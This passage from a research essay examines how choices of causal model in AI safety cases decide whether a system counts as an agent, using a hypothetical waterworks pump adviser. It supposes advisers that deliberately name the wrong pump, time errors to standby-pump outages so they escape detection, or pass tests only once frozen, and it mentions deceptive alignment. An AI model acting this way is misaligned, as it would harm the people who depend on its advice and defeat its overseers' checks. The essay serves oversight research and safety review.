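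The procedure still checks only for systems that agencies should not have reported, and not for systems that they wrongly left out. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems they think are still missing, one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people and one that predicts risk among people on the state's health insurance programme. The modeller who looks for mistakes only in graphs that show an agent is making the same one-sided check.

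None of this shows that an agency deliberately misclassified anything. The law was new, its definition is vague, and whoever filled in the survey at a large department may not have known what all its software did. Copeland and Glaberson say that agencies face no penalty for failing to report, which gives them little reason to lie or to look carefully. California resembles a safety case in that the owner of a system classifies it and an outsider mostly accepts the answer. It is weaker evidence of motive than the New York audits, where a bad result could lead to a lawsuit.

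### How dividing up a system changes people's judgements

A reviewer's judgement may also depend on how the system is depicted. Copeland and Glaberson quote the law professor Ryan Calo's warning that policymakers "fixate on whatever instantiation of technology" its proponents show them. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested something similar with stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the system decides to hack. Participants rated how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

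The researchers then ran both versions with the AI split into a language model that plans the steps and a tool that carries them out.

| Who chose hacking | How the story describes the AI | Rating of the user | Rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One system | 82 | 62 |
| User | Two parts | 89 | 52 for the model, 57 for the tool |
| AI | One system | 51 | 80 |
| AI | Two parts | 25 | 69 for the model, 78 for the tool |

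When the AI chose to hack, dividing it into a language model and a tool halved the user's responsibility rating, although the user had done the same thing in both cases. Carro and Lagnado also report that the division lowered the AI's rating from 80 to 69, but the 69 is for the language model alone. The tool was rated 78, almost the same as the undivided AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many components they see, which leaves less for the user. The task did not require this, because the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

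The figures for the undivided AI come from an earlier experiment with different participants, who were on average about eight years younger, so some of the difference may be due to the people and not the description. The participants were also members of the public judging causes, not reviewers judging agency, and nobody had picked the description to suit a conclusion. If the effect does carry over to reviewers, it would work against a developer who wants the human to seem in charge. Describing an adviser as a predictor plus a display module would make the human seem less important, at least when the AI had chosen what to do.

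Another experiment is closer to the pump operator's situation, because the AI gives the instructions and a person carries them out. When a person followed an AI's instruction to make money by hacking, participants gave the person 84 and the AI 56. A human who gave an AI the same instruction received 82. People may therefore be inclined to see the operator as the cause even when the AI has specified the action, before anyone shows them a graph or a test result. However, the person in the story knows that hacking is wrong and could refuse, while the pump operator can't see the sensors and has no such reason to reject a bad answer.

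## Which modelling choices a safety case should have to justify

A developer can draw several graphs of the same waterworks, and a reviewer may already be inclined to see the operator as in charge, so they need a way to argue about which graph to use without appealing to the verdict it gives. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the modeller to a lawyer who tells a court that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer must be able to justify the model behind this claim, and the other side must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Halpern and Hitchcock write that nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables, but once somebody has chosen a set, the world determines how the variables affect each other. Critics can therefore attack a choice by showing that it leads to wrong or misleading predictions about interventions.

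One of their rules for modelling whether one event caused another also applies to agency. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. In a graph with variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws have the same role, so the graph can't show that Suzy's was the cause. It needs a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. In general, an argument for one explanation over another needs a variable that would differ between them. An adviser that protects the water supply differs from one that only reports the sensor readings in how it responds to the operator's rule. A pump graph that ends at the answer has no variable for this rule, so it can't support one explanation over the other.

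### Criteria from causal modelling

Kenton and colleagues give four pieces of advice on choosing variables:

- Each variable should represent something we are concerned with, either because an agent could use it to influence events or because it is valuable in itself.
- It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. The same goes for the rule that produces it.
- A variable's values should cover every possible outcome, and no two of them should be able to occur together.
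- The variables should be logically independent, meaning that no value of one variable rules out a value of another.

The advice about interventions excludes the graph that contains all four pump variables but treats the operator's rule as fixed, because the experimenter cannot change the rule in that graph.

How many values a variable needs depends on the rest of the graph. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and needs a solid push to open. Two values, "solid push" and "no solid push", are enough to explain whether the door opens. But if the house has an alarm that goes off at the slightest push, the variable needs a third value for a gentle push. At the waterworks, "repaired pump 1" and "repaired pump 2" are enough if the water supply is the only outcome in the graph. If the graph also includes injuries to the operator, the variable may also need to distinguish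 whether the operator switched off the power first.

Requiring variables to be logically independent can exclude helpful graphs as well as misleading ones. A developer who uses the database entry "a repair was made" as the outcome can't also keep a variable recording which pump the operator repaired, because repairing pump 1 rules out "no repair was made". This is a good reason to reject the graph, though the developer can satisfy the rule by dropping the more detailed variable. The rule also excludes a graph of the fault, the answer and whether the answer is correct, since nobody can make the adviser name the faulty pump and be wrong. That graph usefully shows that the adviser is goal-directed towards accuracy. The developer can keep the information by replacing correctness with an inspector's mark, which an experimenter could change without changing the fault or the answer.

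Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, sets out and criticises a longer list proposed by the philosopher Jim Woodward. One of Woodward's criteria is that changing a variable should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest. Total cholesterol and a follow-rate of 50% both fail this test because each can stand for situations with different effects. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the ambiguity about cholesterol would remain even in a study with no confounding or random error.

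Woodward also recommends variables that satisfy the *causal Markov condition*. Once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects should give us more information about it. This condition excludes the graph that leaves out the fault, because the fault affects both the answer and the supply.

Some of Woodward's other criteria can lead a developer to choose the wrong graph. For example, he prefers causal relationships that stay stable when background conditions change. A frozen adviser responds to the sensors in the same way every day, but a new manual could cut how often the operator follows its advice from 95% of the time to 5%. A developer could therefore cite stability to justify ending the graph at the adviser's answer. That would leave out the relationship between the answer and the operator's action, which the adaptation test has to vary.

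This is not really a fault in the list, because Woodward designed it for causal explanation and argues that we should judge criteria by how well they serve an inquiry's aim. *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper on structural causal models, likewise concludes that the choice of model is subjective and depends partly on the model's use. A safety case has a definite use, but none of these criteria identifies the harms that matter. Kenton and colleagues come closest by asking for variables "that we are concerned with", but this lets the developer choose the concerns.

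### Outcomes and routes from the hazard analysis

Engineers normally list the harms a system could cause in a *hazard analysis*. Lee and colleagues mention the traditional techniques of fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from the ways each part can fail. We could base a further criterion for causal models on these lists. A model is *admissible* in a safety case only if it contains every outcome named in the hazard analysis and every route by which an answer can lead to one of them, including routes through the operator. A route doesn't need its own variable, since an arrow from the answer to the supply can represent the route through the operator.

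The main argument for this criterion is that whoever draws the graph no longer decides what is relevant. The criterion also helps meet the adaptation test's requirement that the graph include what the system values, or a step towards it.

The next table applies the criteria to pump graphs in which the adaptation test detects no agent, even though the adviser adjusts its answers to protect the supply or did so during training.

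| Graph | Kenton and colleagues' advice | Woodward's criteria | Hazard-based criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, answer | Passes unless the modeller is concerned with the supply | Passes | Fails |
| Fault, answer, "a repair was made" | Passes unless the modeller is concerned with the supply | Passes unless the supply is a variable of interest | Fails |
| Answer, repair, supply | Passes | Fails, because it omits a common cause | Passes |
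| All four variables, with fixed rules | Fails, because nobody can change the rules | Passes | Passes |
| All four variables, tested only after engineers froze the adviser | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The hazard-based criterion does not replace the others, because it allows a graph without the fault. All the criteria allow the graph in the last row, but its verdict applies to the frozen adviser and not to its training. The developer therefore has to justify the time span and the treatment of training separately.

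One objection is that a system may pursue a goal that no hazard analysis mentions, but including the routes helps with this. Suppose pump 2 takes longer to repair, and an adviser always names it to lengthen the operator's shift. The adviser names the faulty pump half the time, so its score for the supply is 0. But the operator's repair is a step towards a longer shift, and if the investigator makes the repair the target, the adviser gets the maximum score of 0.69, because always naming pump 2 is the only optimal policy for getting pump 2 repaired. The adaptation test would also detect this goal. If the operator began doing the opposite of the advice, the adviser would switch to naming pump 1, even if repairs no longer affected the supply.

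Scoring the fault and the repair together can cover outcomes that nobody has thought of. MacDermott and colleagues' result about intermediate variables implies that a score near zero for the pair would rule out a high score for anything the answers affect only through the repair. But even an honest adviser scores 0.37, so a useful one won't score near zero, and the developer still needs the adaptation test.

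A hazard analysis often lists outcomes that nobody should cause in an experiment, such as contaminated drinking water. The developer can instead use an earlier step, such as an open valve, as the target, but then has to show that the answers could lead to contamination only through that valve.

### When the developer writes the hazard list

A developer could choose the hazard list to suit itself, just as it could choose the variables. If the list contains "the adviser names the wrong pump" instead of "the water supply fails", a graph that ends at an inspector's mark becomes admissible. California's first inventory of high-risk systems had the same weakness, because the agencies classified their own systems.

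Halpern and Hitchcock's theory of causation has a similar problem. It lets the modeller rank situations by how normal they are and disregard those less normal than what actually happened. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the drinker to survive, and the theory gives the same answer if the modeller ranks poisoning as abnormal. But a modeller could use the ranking to deny any causal claim.

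Halpern and Hitchcock answer that critics can appeal to standards that the modeller did not invent. If a seat belt breaks in a crash and was weaker than the law requires, a court could judge the faulty belt a cause of the passenger's death. If the belt met the legal standard, the court would blame the extreme forces of the crash instead. They think such standards give critics a rational basis for objecting to a bad ranking, though they do not expect the standards to identify a single correct one.

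Critics can also check a hazard list against outside evidence, such as incident records from other waterworks, the operating company's legal duties, and the list the plant used before it had an AI adviser. They can use the developer's sales claims too. If the developer advertises that the adviser raises the chance of keeping the water running from 50% to 86%, it has conceded that the adviser's answers affect the water supply, so the supply belongs in the graph.

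Somebody other than the developer should also check the list. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine safety cases for completeness and consistency. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) similarly says that causal models need a clear rationale, discussion and ideally peer review.

Outside evidence helps least with hazards that are new with AI. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that its behaviour depends heavily on its prompts and tools. Old incident records won't contain a hazard that arises from a new capability. The developer should therefore date the hazard list and review it whenever the model, its prompts or its tools change.

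### Why an admissible model can be incomplete

Every model leaves something out, but much of the detail makes no difference. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding a variable to an existing path should not change which events count as causes. For example, if lightning starts a forest fire, the graph could include a small brush fire in between. Adding a new path can change the result, as it did for Suzy and Billy. They present this as an intuition and call for a fuller mathematical treatment. The same pattern held for agency in the pump graph, where leaving out the repair as a separate variable changed neither test's result. Developers should therefore spend more effort on finding paths than on describing each one in detail.

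Halpern and Hitchcock also count it in a model's favour if the verdict stays the same when the modeller adds variables. This is reassuring only if the added variables could have changed the verdict. If the graph ends at the answer, adding detail about the sensors cannot change it.

An experiment can reveal routes that nobody has listed. Suppose the display shows randomly chosen answers, and an operator who can't see it picks a pump to repair. If the supply holds more often when the display happens to be right, the answers must be affecting it by another route, perhaps through a dispatcher who reads the display and redirects water. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that there are no other routes, because small effects take many repairs to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the supply holds requires about 400 repairs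 with right answers and 400 with wrong ones. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% requires about 40,000 of each.

This experiment, like the earlier trials with random answers, is too risky for an operating plant. But here a simulator is no substitute, because it contains only the routes its programmers thought of. A test rig with real staff would be better.

Rice defends a more practical reason for leaving things out, that modellers have to work with the data and techniques available to them. Rice calls this the "tyranny of availability" and illustrates it with a model of how chronic wasting disease spreads among mule deer. The researchers divided the landscape into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the available measurements were at that scale. Averaging over the smaller details cut the time for a one-year simulation from 45 hours to 3.85 seconds. Rice thinks such reasons can justify a choice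 of variables, but adds that modellers should then claim only to have the best of the variables available.

An engineer whose log does not record the fault could use the same defence. The defence is justified in the deer case partly because the researchers showed that the faster model gave similar results. The waterworks engineer could test whether the missing variable matters by running twenty repairs with random answers, so the lack of data is a reason to run that experiment rather than to accept the graph.

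### The choices one by one

A developer who claims that a system is not an agent should have to give evidence for any assumption that removes an arrow between an answer and a listed outcome, or that prevents the system from responding to a change. Assumptions that keep the arrow need no evidence, because they make it harder to conclude by mistake that the system is not an agent. Under this rule, some harmless systems will undergo more testing than necessary.

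| Choice | What the developer must justify | Evidence that would do it | What the developer may assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Leaving out any part of the deployment that produces, selects or passes on answers | An inventory of the parts, with version numbers | Unconnected parts, such as the billing software, are irrelevant |
| Target outcomes | Leaving out any outcome in the hazard analysis | A demonstration that the answers can't reach it | Targets that are steps on the way to an outcome are acceptable if the answers have no other route to it |
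| Inputs | Leaving out anything that affects both the answer and a target | Trials with random answers | Inputs that affect the target only through the answer can be left out |
| Operator's rule | Any claim that the operator ignores the advice or catches its errors | Records from this deployment, including deliberate wrong answers | The operator follows the advice |
| Level of detail | Each merger of variables or values | Trials that set the merged variable in different ways and have the same effect on every target | Differences that affect no target can be ignored |
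| Time span | Ending the analysis before the effects of answers can return as prompts, records or training data | A record of what data the system receives, and from where | Later effects can be ignored if nothing returns to the system or its successors |
| Training process | Any claim that nobody trained or selected the system for the effects of its answers | Training objectives, reasons for choosing each version, and retraining with a changed operator | Training may have favoured such effects, if there are no records |
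| Allowed interventions | Any rule that the experimenter holds fixed | A demonstration that nothing in the deployment could change it | The laws of physics stay the same |

System boundaries are harder to set for AI than in traditional engineering. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications rely on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. If the pump adviser uses such a model, its behaviour could change without anyone at the waterworks touching it. The safety case should therefore name the version the developer tested, and the claim should lapse when that version changes.

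The operator's rule raises a different problem. *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences* (2019) argues that Woodward's criteria are difficult to apply to social science. "Trust in the adviser" would be a poor variable because people could measure it in many ways, and it is unclear how an experimenter would set it. It is better to record how often the operator follows right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. The developer can measure both by occasionally inserting wrong answers and change both by rewriting the manual.

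Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the choice of a variable's time span with a careless camper. He will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire himself. If the graph has a single variable for "a forest fire", the trip and the fire depend on each other, and the equations have no solution. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June solves the problem.

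If engineers use a repair log to retrain the adviser every quarter, they create the same kind of loop, because the adviser's answers affect the log and the log affects its later answers. A modeller who uses one variable for the log might delete an arrow to remove the loop. Deleting the arrow from the answers to the log would hide the adviser's influence on its own training. Using a separate variable for each quarter's log keeps both arrows.

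Even if the experimenter is allowed to change every rule, the changes can be too small or the adviser may not learn of them. Before running the adaptation test, the developer should calculate which answer would best serve each target before the change and which would best serve it afterwards, and show that the two answers differ. The developer should also run the test on an adviser built to protect the supply. If that adviser doesn't change its answers either, the test provides no evidence that any other adviser is not an agent.

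These requirements still leave the modeller some freedom, and *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats an earlier judgement that building a good model is more of an art than a science. For example, a pump graph can meet every requirement in the table with or without the sensor readings, but the two versions give the adviser different scores.

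## Testing a non-agency claim across several models

Several causal models of the pump adviser may meet a safety case's standards, so a developer who claims that the adviser is not an agent must say how many of those models the claim has to hold in. Requiring only one is too weak, because the graph that ends at the answer makes the claim true of every adviser, including one that names pumps in order to keep the water running.

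"There is no model in which the adviser is an agent" is too strong. A modeller can make almost any system count as an agent by choosing a trivial goal, such as one that values all outcomes equally. A more useful claim covers only admissible models and the outcomes in the hazard analysis:

```
Too weak:    for at least one model M,
             the system is not an agent in M

Too strong:  for every model M and every outcome Y,
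             the system is not an agent in M with respect to Y

Workable:    for every admissible model M and every listed outcome Y,
             the system is not an agent in M with respect to Y
```

The workable claim rules out the short graph because that graph omits the water supply. It also avoids trivial goals. For example, an adviser that adapts to inspectors' records is an agent with respect to agreeing with the inspectors, but this doesn't count against it unless that agreement is a listed harm.

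If no model meets the standards, perhaps because nobody can change the operator's rule, then the claim that a system is not an agent "in every admissible model" is trivially true of any system. The developer therefore has to produce at least one admissible model and show that the test detects an agent in it when the adviser is one.

The claim also has to name the test, because an honest adviser passes the adaptation test but scores 0.37 for the supply on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. A fixed limit on that score would not work well across models, because the measure adds up the evidence from every decision. The score is 0.37 for a graph of one repair and 3.7 for a graph of ten independent repairs, although the adviser behaves the same way in both.

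There may be infinitely many admissible models. The theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues reduces the number that need testing, because an adviser whose rule never responds to any other rule in a detailed graph is also a non-agent in many coarser graphs. The developer can only test a selection of the models that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Running every defensible analysis

Statisticians can use multiverse analysis to report the results of all the reasonable ways to analyse their data. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give an example with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two estimation methods, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses of one question. They add that researchers must check whole combinations, because choices that are fine separately may not work together.

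*Specification-curve analysis* is a related method that plots the results in order of size and shows which choices led to each. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening. The paper identified 1,728 reasonable analyses, which differed in, for example, which storms they included and how they measured a name's femininity. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one death fewer to twelve more. Most estimates were in the direction the original researchers had predicted, but only 37 analyses supported their finding. Critics had already published four letters proposing analyses in which the effect disappeared, and *Specification Curve* notes that nearly 1,700 such letters were possible.

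They also tested whether chance could explain the results as a whole. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and repeated all 1,728 analyses many times. Someone testing for agency could do something similar with an adviser that is only a fixed table of sensor readings and pump names. Any model in which this adviser seems to protect the water supply gives a false positive.

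Researchers have already used the method on AI systems, though not to study agency. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses it to prevent "fairness hacking", in which someone selects the options that make a model look fair. The paper varies decisions about both building and evaluating a model to see which ones affect the fairness scores most.

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) shows why counting the results of a multiverse analysis as votes can mislead. Five choices with two options each produce 32 analyses. If one option is better justified in each choice, only one of the 32 analyses (3%) uses the better-justified option every time, and the other 31 can hide its result.

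In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the most likely to be correct. The alternative is to treat any result that occurs even once as possible, provided that every analysis in the set is justified. They say that researchers usually find this reading unattractive because papers that confirm something are more valued. But it suits a safety case well, because a single admissible model that shows an agent contradicts the claim that no admissible model does.

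### Sixteen models of the waterworks

We can run a small multiverse on the label-trained adviser, which learned from inspectors' records, and the outcome-trained one, which learned from whether the water kept running. The modeller makes three choices:

- The variables are the fault and the answer; the answer, the repair and the supply; the fault, the answer and the supply; or all four.
- Engineers either freeze the adviser before the test or retrain it after the operator's rule changes.
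- The experimenter lowers the follow-rate from 95% to either 60% or 5%.

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 models. The table shows the results of the adaptation test with respect to the water supply. Each row covers four models, two with a frozen adviser and two with a retrained one.

| Variables and new follow-rate | Admissible? | Outcome-trained, frozen | Outcome-trained, retrained | Label-trained, either way |
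|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and answer; 60% or 5% | No, it omits the supply | No agent | No agent | No agent |
| Answer, repair and supply; 60% or 5% | No, it omits a common cause | No agent | No agent | No agent |
| Fault, answer and supply, with or without the repair; 60% | No, the change is too small to make a different answer better | No agent | No agent | No agent |
| Fault, answer and supply, with or without the repair; 5% | Yes | No agent | Agent | No agent |

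For the outcome-trained adviser, only four of the 16 models are admissible, and two of those four show an agent. A developer who counted all 16 could truthfully report that 14 of them, or 88%, show no agent. The developer could raise that figure to 94% by adding 16 versions of the graph that ends at the answer, each with a different description of the sensors. For the label-trained adviser, none of the four admissible models shows an agent.

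The multiverse analysis is useful mainly because it shows which modelling choice changes the verdict. Among the admissible models, including the repair does not change the verdict, but including retraining reverses it. A reviewer who saw only one graph of the frozen adviser would not know this.

### Who proposes the models, and when

A developer who picks the models after seeing the results can leave out those that give unfavourable results, so developers should choose the models before testing. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend committing in advance to the whole set of reasonable analyses. Researchers who commit to just one must rely on its result and don't learn whether another would have shown the opposite.

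Writing the test plan in advance still leaves room for selection. Short and colleagues warn that researchers can favour analyses they expect to give the result they want. A developer who understands the adaptation test knows that retraining might expose the outcome-trained adviser as an agent, and can leave retraining out of the plan even months before the test.

Outsiders should therefore propose some of the models. Short and colleagues describe projects in which independent experts each contribute the analysis they prefer. The waterworks could ask five engineers from other plants to draw a graph each, and give them the hazard list and maintenance records but no test results. If each has a 30% chance of thinking of retraining, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. But five engineers who learned from the same textbook might all overlook it.

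The waterworks could also pay a critic for each admissible model that shows an agent, to offset the developer's interest in finding none. The critic would have to meet the same standards as the developer, and a reviewer should decide whether each graph is admissible before anyone tests it. Otherwise the two sides will argue about admissibility when they already know which side the graph helps.

Testing more models also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose experimental error gives each admissible model a 2% chance of wrongly showing an agent. With 20 models and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If an agent verdict counts only when a repeat of the experiment confirms it, the chance falls to about 0.8%.

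A related proposal is for regulators to read a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Asking a critic for models is a smaller change, because the critic's graphs become part of the developer's own safety case.

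### When admissible models disagree

Models may give different results because they are built to answer different questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad make this point about statistical analyses that control for different variables, and argue that such analyses don't belong in the same multiverse analysis. Similarly, some models of the outcome-trained adviser describe the frozen adviser, and others describe its training. The developer can still claim that the frozen adviser is not an agent, but that claim is of little use if the waterworks plans to retrain the adviser every quarter.

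Other disagreements are about facts, and an experiment may resolve them. Suppose a developer says an adviser relies only on the sensors, while a critic says it also reads the repair log and adapts to what happened after its earlier answers. As long as the operator usually follows the advice, both graphs fit the records, so reanalysing them couldn't settle the disagreement. Engineers could swap the pump labels on a test rig, let the log fill up with failed repairs and then stage five more faults. An adviser that uses only the sensors would name the faulty pump 90% of the time, and one that had adapted would name it 10% of the time. If the engineers went by the majority of the five answers, they would choose the wrong explanation less than 1% of the time. The experiment assumes that the adviser can't tell the rig from the plant, since it might otherwise adapt only in the plant.

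The hardest disagreements are about which models to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe a team that ran a specification-curve analysis on three data sets and concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Another team doubted some of the first team's decisions, ran its own specification-curve analysis on the same data, and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. Both teams ran many analyses but disagreed about which to include.

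A reviewer can sometimes avoid this dispute by checking whether a conclusion holds up across the models that one side accepts. In the hurricane case, critics objected to how the original researchers had treated outliers and property damage. Simonsohn and colleagues kept those choices and found that changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant, so readers did not have to decide who was right about the outliers. Similarly, if a developer's claim fails in a model that the developer accepts, the reviewer does not have to decide whether the critic's models are acceptable.

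If the claim fails only in the critic's models, and the reviewer finds those models admissible, the safety case can no longer include the words "in every admissible model". If the waterworks still wants to use the adviser, it has to decide how much protection to pay for.

### The cost of each error

Wrongly accepting that an adviser is not an agent may lead to harm, while wrongly treating it as one wastes money on safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that extra safeguards, such as a second engineer who reads the sensors independently, cost £200,000. They prevent an expected loss of £10 million if the adviser is an agent with respect to a listed harm, and nothing otherwise. The safeguards are worth buying if the probability that the adviser is such an agent exceeds 200,000 / 10,000,000 = 2%.

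As in the earlier example of a reviewer who receives a single graph, assume even odds at the start that the system contains an agent, a 10% chance that any one graph misses an agent, and no false alarms. None of the graphs the reviewer sees shows an agent.

| What the reviewer receives | Probability that the adviser is an agent | Expected loss without extra safeguards | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
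| One graph that the developer picked from 20 independent ones | 47% | £4.7 million | Buy safeguards |
| One graph fixed before testing | 9.1% | £909,000 | Buy safeguards |
| Two graphs fixed before testing, where the second shares the first's blind spot half the time | 5.2% | £521,000 | Buy safeguards |
| Two independent graphs fixed before testing | 1.0% | £99,000 | Do without |

In the third row, if the first graph misses an agent, the second has a 50% chance of missing it for the same reason and a 10% chance of missing it in the remaining cases, or 55% in all. The reviewer learns much less from this second graph than from an independent one, so a developer with a limited budget should look for a different kind of model before adding variations on the first.

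The decision also depends on the available safeguards. If the only safeguard were switching the adviser off, using it would mean that the water supply held after 50% of faults instead of 86%, so the waterworks might reasonably accept more than a 2% risk.

For a very large harm, such as a loss of £10 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.002%, and the reviewer would need five independent graphs instead of two. Probably nobody could draw five graphs of the same adviser that share no blind spots. Feakins and colleagues note that if there is any chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite, which would make every safeguard worth buying. They suggest the British safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This doesn't require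 an exact probability that the adviser is an agent, but somebody still has to judge what is grossly disproportionate.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Feakins and colleagues quote a British Ministry of Defence definition under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The waterworks claim should be equally specific. It could read, "In every admissible model of this plant, this version of the label-trained adviser is not an agent, by the adaptation test, with respect to failure of the water supply." The next table breaks the claim into parts.

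| Part of the claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The models cover every listed harm and every route to it | The hazard analysis and trials with random answers | Someone finds a missing route, such as a dispatcher who reads the display |
| Nobody chose the models for their verdicts | A dated list of models, including those from outsiders | The list changed after testing began |
| The test can find an agent | A test on an adviser built to protect the supply | The test misses that adviser |
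| No admissible model shows an agent | The results for every model on the list | A repeated experiment shows an agent in one of them |
| Training did not favour answers for their effect on the supply | The training objective and a retraining experiment | Engineers chose between versions by how well the water kept running |
| The result still applies | Version numbers and monitoring | The model, the manual or the training data changes |

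Lee and colleagues propose a registry that would store approved versions of safety cases so that overseers can trace changes. The same registry could hold the list of models, dated before the tests.

A safety case also needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for going straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without such an argument. "The adviser is not an agent, because it passed the adaptation test" has the same gap. It needs an argument that the test used a large enough change, that the adviser could learn of the change, and that the graph contained the outcome at stake.

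They also criticize safety cases for advanced AI for relying too much on tests just before release. An aircraft is safe, they write, because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. The outcome-trained adviser supports their point, since it passes the adaptation test once engineers have frozen it, and the reason it gives its answers can be found only in its training history.

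The waterworks may be unable to get that history if it buys its adviser from another company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, say that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could include in their own safety cases, but that developers do not currently provide one.

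Barrett and colleagues mainly worry that whoever approves a system may not understand the safety case, particularly when people are in a hurry or AI has written some of the documents. They suggest questions that could expose a weak case, and one fits the waterworks exactly: "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" They would also have the decision-maker predict how the case would change if the boundary moved, and explain why this framing of the decision was chosen over others. These checks matter because someone who understands everything within the chosen frame may still be answering the wrong question.

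They also ask whether each simplification is "true enough" for the decision. For example, treating the operator as a channel that reverses 5% of answers at random is true enough for testing whether the adviser adapts to the operator, but not for estimating how many of the adviser's errors a knowledgeable operator would catch, because it assumes the operator rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate.

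Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that the method could be applied and that applying it changed the safety case. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them, so it is unknown whether passing them leads to better decisions.

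Official bodies have given more help with the general form of a safety case than with non-agency claims. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues suggest that reviewers check safety cases against the Australian AI Safety Standard or ISO 42001, an international standard. But Feakins and colleagues say that other industries derive specific safety requirements from established standards, which advanced AI lacks. A developer and its reviewer would therefore have to agree on their own rules for which models are admissible.

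### Arguing about each hazard instead

All this work might be unnecessary, because the managers of the waterworks want to keep the water running and could ask the developer to show that it will, whether or not the adviser is an agent. The example safety case that Feakins and colleagues present has this form. Its main claim is that an AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. Under this claim, it lists hazardous events and the controls for each one during development, at deployment and afterwards.

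Suppose the plant has a standby pump that takes over if the supply fails, and that this pump is out of service 1% of the time. With an honest adviser, the supply fails after 14% of faults, so customers lose their water after 0.14 × 0.01 = 0.14% of faults. Now suppose the adviser wants to cut off the water and always knows which pump is faulty. It names the healthy pump, the operator repairs that pump 95% of the time, and customers lose their water after 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% of faults. If the managers can accept a rate of 1%, the developer only has to show that the adviser can't affect the standby pump, and doesn't need to establish whether the adviser is an agent.

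This argument avoids disputes about what an agent is and uses quantities that engineers already know how to measure. It also covers harm from systems without goals. An honest adviser that is wrong 10% of the time may cause serious damage, and showing that it is not an agent does not prevent this.

If the managers need a rate below 0.5%, they can't accept the worst case, and the developer has to rely on the figure of 0.14%. That figure comes from multiplying the adviser's average record by the average availability of the standby pump. But an adviser that knew when the standby pump was out of service could give bad advice only then. If it had to rely on the sensors, the customers would lose their water after 0.86 × 0.01 = 0.86% of faults, six times the developer's figure. The success rate of the operator's repairs would fall only from 86% to 85.3%, and it would take many thousands of repairs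 to notice the difference.

Multiplying the two averages is valid only if the adviser doesn't time its errors to coincide with the outages. That condition is a claim about whether the adviser's answers depend on their consequences, so it raises the question of agency again, even if the word "agency" never appears. The same question arises in the example by Feakins and colleagues. One of their two hazardous events is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and nobody can assess that hazard without asking what the system's goals are.

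Dropping the label also loses some generality. A list of hazards covers only the harms someone thought of, and a system with a goal may reach it by a route nobody listed. Evidence that an adviser never adapts its answers to the effects they have would give some assurance about unlisted harms, but only for the kinds of effect the experimenters varied.

A developer could therefore begin with the worst case for each hazard and test for adaptation only where that case is unacceptable. At the waterworks, the developer would tell the adviser that the standby pump is out of service when it is working, and see whether the adviser starts naming the wrong pump.
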